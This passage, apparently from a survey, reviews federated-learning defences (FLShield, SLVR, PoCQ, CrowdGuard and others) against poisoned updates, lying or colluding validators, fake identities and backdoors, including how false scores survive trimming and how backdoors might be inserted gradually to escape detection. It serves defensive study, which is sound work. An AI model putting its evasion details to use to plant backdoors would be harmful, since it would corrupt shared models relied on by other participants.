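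Kabir and colleagues also designed two attacks in which malicious validators adjust their reports to look honest while pushing malicious blends into the better half. FLShield still excluded every malicious update in all but one of the tests, and 90% of them in the remaining one. Without the outlier filter, it excluded only 10%, and the model recognised 15.7% of the attacked class. Protection against lying validators so depends almost entirely on the filter, which works only if most reports are honest and similar.

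Reporting by class helps make clients' reports similar. In a test where half of each client's examples came from one main class, the average distance between reports was 0.0128 for clients with different main classes and 0.0126 for clients with the same one. But reporting by class removes only the effect of how common each class is. Two hospitals' reports could still differ if their scanners produce different-looking images of the same disease.

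### SLVR: testing on data that nobody can read

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) keeps both the updates and the validation data hidden. Each client splits its update and some of its examples into pieces that reveal nothing individually, and sends them to several computing nodes. The nodes use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique for calculating a result without seeing the inputs. Privacy therefore depends on most of the nodes not colluding.

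If *m* clients are malicious, the nodes pick 2*m* + 1 clients at random to check each update. They measure how much the update raises accuracy on each of these clients' examples, drop the *m*/2 highest and *m*/2 lowest results, and average the rest. They then discard the *m* lowest-scoring updates, remove any that are unusually long, and combine the others. Only the combined result becomes visible.

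The experiments used 100 clients and let malicious validators assign the most extreme scores possible: a gain of 100 percentage points for every malicious update and a loss of 100 for every honest one. The table shows accuracy when 10% of clients are malicious and the attack is adapted to each defence.

| Dataset | Best of four other checks | SLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.5% | 97.4% |
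| Clothing images | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| House numbers | 43.1% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.1% | 73.3% |

SLVR did better without a public validation set than three of the other checks did with one of 10,000 images. With 20% of clients malicious, it still reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after longer training. None of the attacks was a backdoor.

Choosing 2*m* + 1 validators guarantees an honest majority, but the trimming can still leave false scores in the average. With 10 malicious clients, each update gets 21 scores, and the nodes drop the five highest and five lowest. If six of the 21 validators are malicious, one false score survives and can add nine percentage points to a malicious update's average. Late in training, when honest updates bring small gains, that could rank the malicious update near the top. False scores should survive in under 1% of cases with 10 malicious clients, but in roughly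 a tenth of cases with 20. Dropping *m* scores at each end would leave only the median, which malicious validators could not push beyond the range of honest scores.

SLVR also coped with changing data. Choi and colleagues began with clients that held handwritten digits, then switched 20 clients at a time to photographed house numbers. Two checks based on a fixed set of handwritten digits rejected every update from the switched clients, while SLVR kept learning. However, they turned off SLVR's limit on length for this test, so they tested a different version from the one that withstood the attacks.

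The privacy protection makes validation slow. With 20 clients, ten validation examples from each and a mid-sized image model, the accuracy check took about 7 minutes on a simulated local network and 58 minutes on a slower one. Those timings assume the computing nodes follow the protocol.

### Collusion and fake validators

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) tested two related systems, VBFL and LBFL, but not BaFFLe, FLShield or SLVR. In VBFL and LBFL, participants use their private data to vote on each other's updates, without a central server. The tests simulated 20 participants with unevenly distributed images of colon tissue. Across five attacks, with four malicious participants in each, VBFL excluded 12 of 20 attackers and 25 of 80 honest participants. LBFL excluded 12 attackers and 42 honest participants. When the number of attackers who reversed their updates rose from 8 to 10,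 accuracy collapsed to 18.6% for VBFL and 4.7% for LBFL.

Abed and colleagues argue that such votes are hard to police because nobody else can check a result based on private data. A validator who rejects every rival may look like one with unusual examples. In PoCQ, validators instead publish measurements of each update's size and direction, which others can recompute. The system removes validators whose votes contradict the evidence. The paper reports that this exposes colluding validators who reject everything.

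But to achieve this, PoCQ gives up validation data and compares each update with the median of the other updates. With uneven data, it rejected none of the updates from LIE, the attack that imitates honest updates, and collapsed when half of the participants reversed their updates. So votes may be wrong even when others can check them.

Any voting system also has to control who gets a vote. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) finds that in an open network, where an attacker can create new identities freely, giving every identity an equal vote fails once fake identities outnumber honest participants. Kabir and colleagues allow for fake clients in FLShield, but assume these remain a minority.

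### What improves, what weakens, and what still escapes

Client validation mainly improves representativeness, because the test data come from the clients themselves. It also improves privacy, although clients still reveal a vote in BaFFLe and a set of losses in FLShield. It weakens integrity, because nobody has inspected the examples and nobody can be sure that a validator used them honestly. The effect on independence is mixed, because attackers cannot see most of the test data but may be among the validators.

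Even when the clients' data are representative, rare groups may have too few votes to affect the result. Suppose 2% of clients write in a minority dialect and an attack harms only them. A random panel of ten includes at least one such client in 18% of rounds, but at least five in fewer than one round in a million. BaFFLe with a threshold of five would almost never reject the model on their votes alone.

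The protections against lying make this worse. If only one of SLVR's 21 validators measures a large loss, the trimming drops that score. FLShield's filter may discard an entire report for the same reason. Reserving places for known minorities would have the same drawbacks as FoggyTrust's separate groups.

A backdoor is even harder to detect when its trigger appears in no client's data, and tests on the server's data have the same problem. BaFFLe and FLShield can catch such a backdoor only through its side effects on ordinary examples. In FLShield, training on more backdoored examples meant training on fewer clean ones, so the blends improved less on the normal task. Using few enough backdoored examples to avoid detection also made the attack ineffective. But an attacker might insert the backdoor gradually, so that BaFFLe's record of accepted models shifts with it.

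Testing only with the attacker's full trigger can also miss a model's response to parts of it. FLShield's backdoor tests used an attack in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, found that models trained this way often respond to a single piece. The most effective piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% when the attackers trained on the whole trigger. Evaluations of a defence should therefore also report success rates for the separate pieces.

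*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) looks for backdoors inside the model instead. Its validators compare how the hidden layers of different clients' models respond to ordinary examples, on the reasoning that a backdoor must change some of these responses even if it leaves the final answers unchanged. In many tests, this identified every poisoned model without rejecting a clean one. The validators work inside secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that keep the models confidential and can prove which code ran. An enclave cannot prove that the client supplied honest data, so the server still has to cluster the votes and assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.
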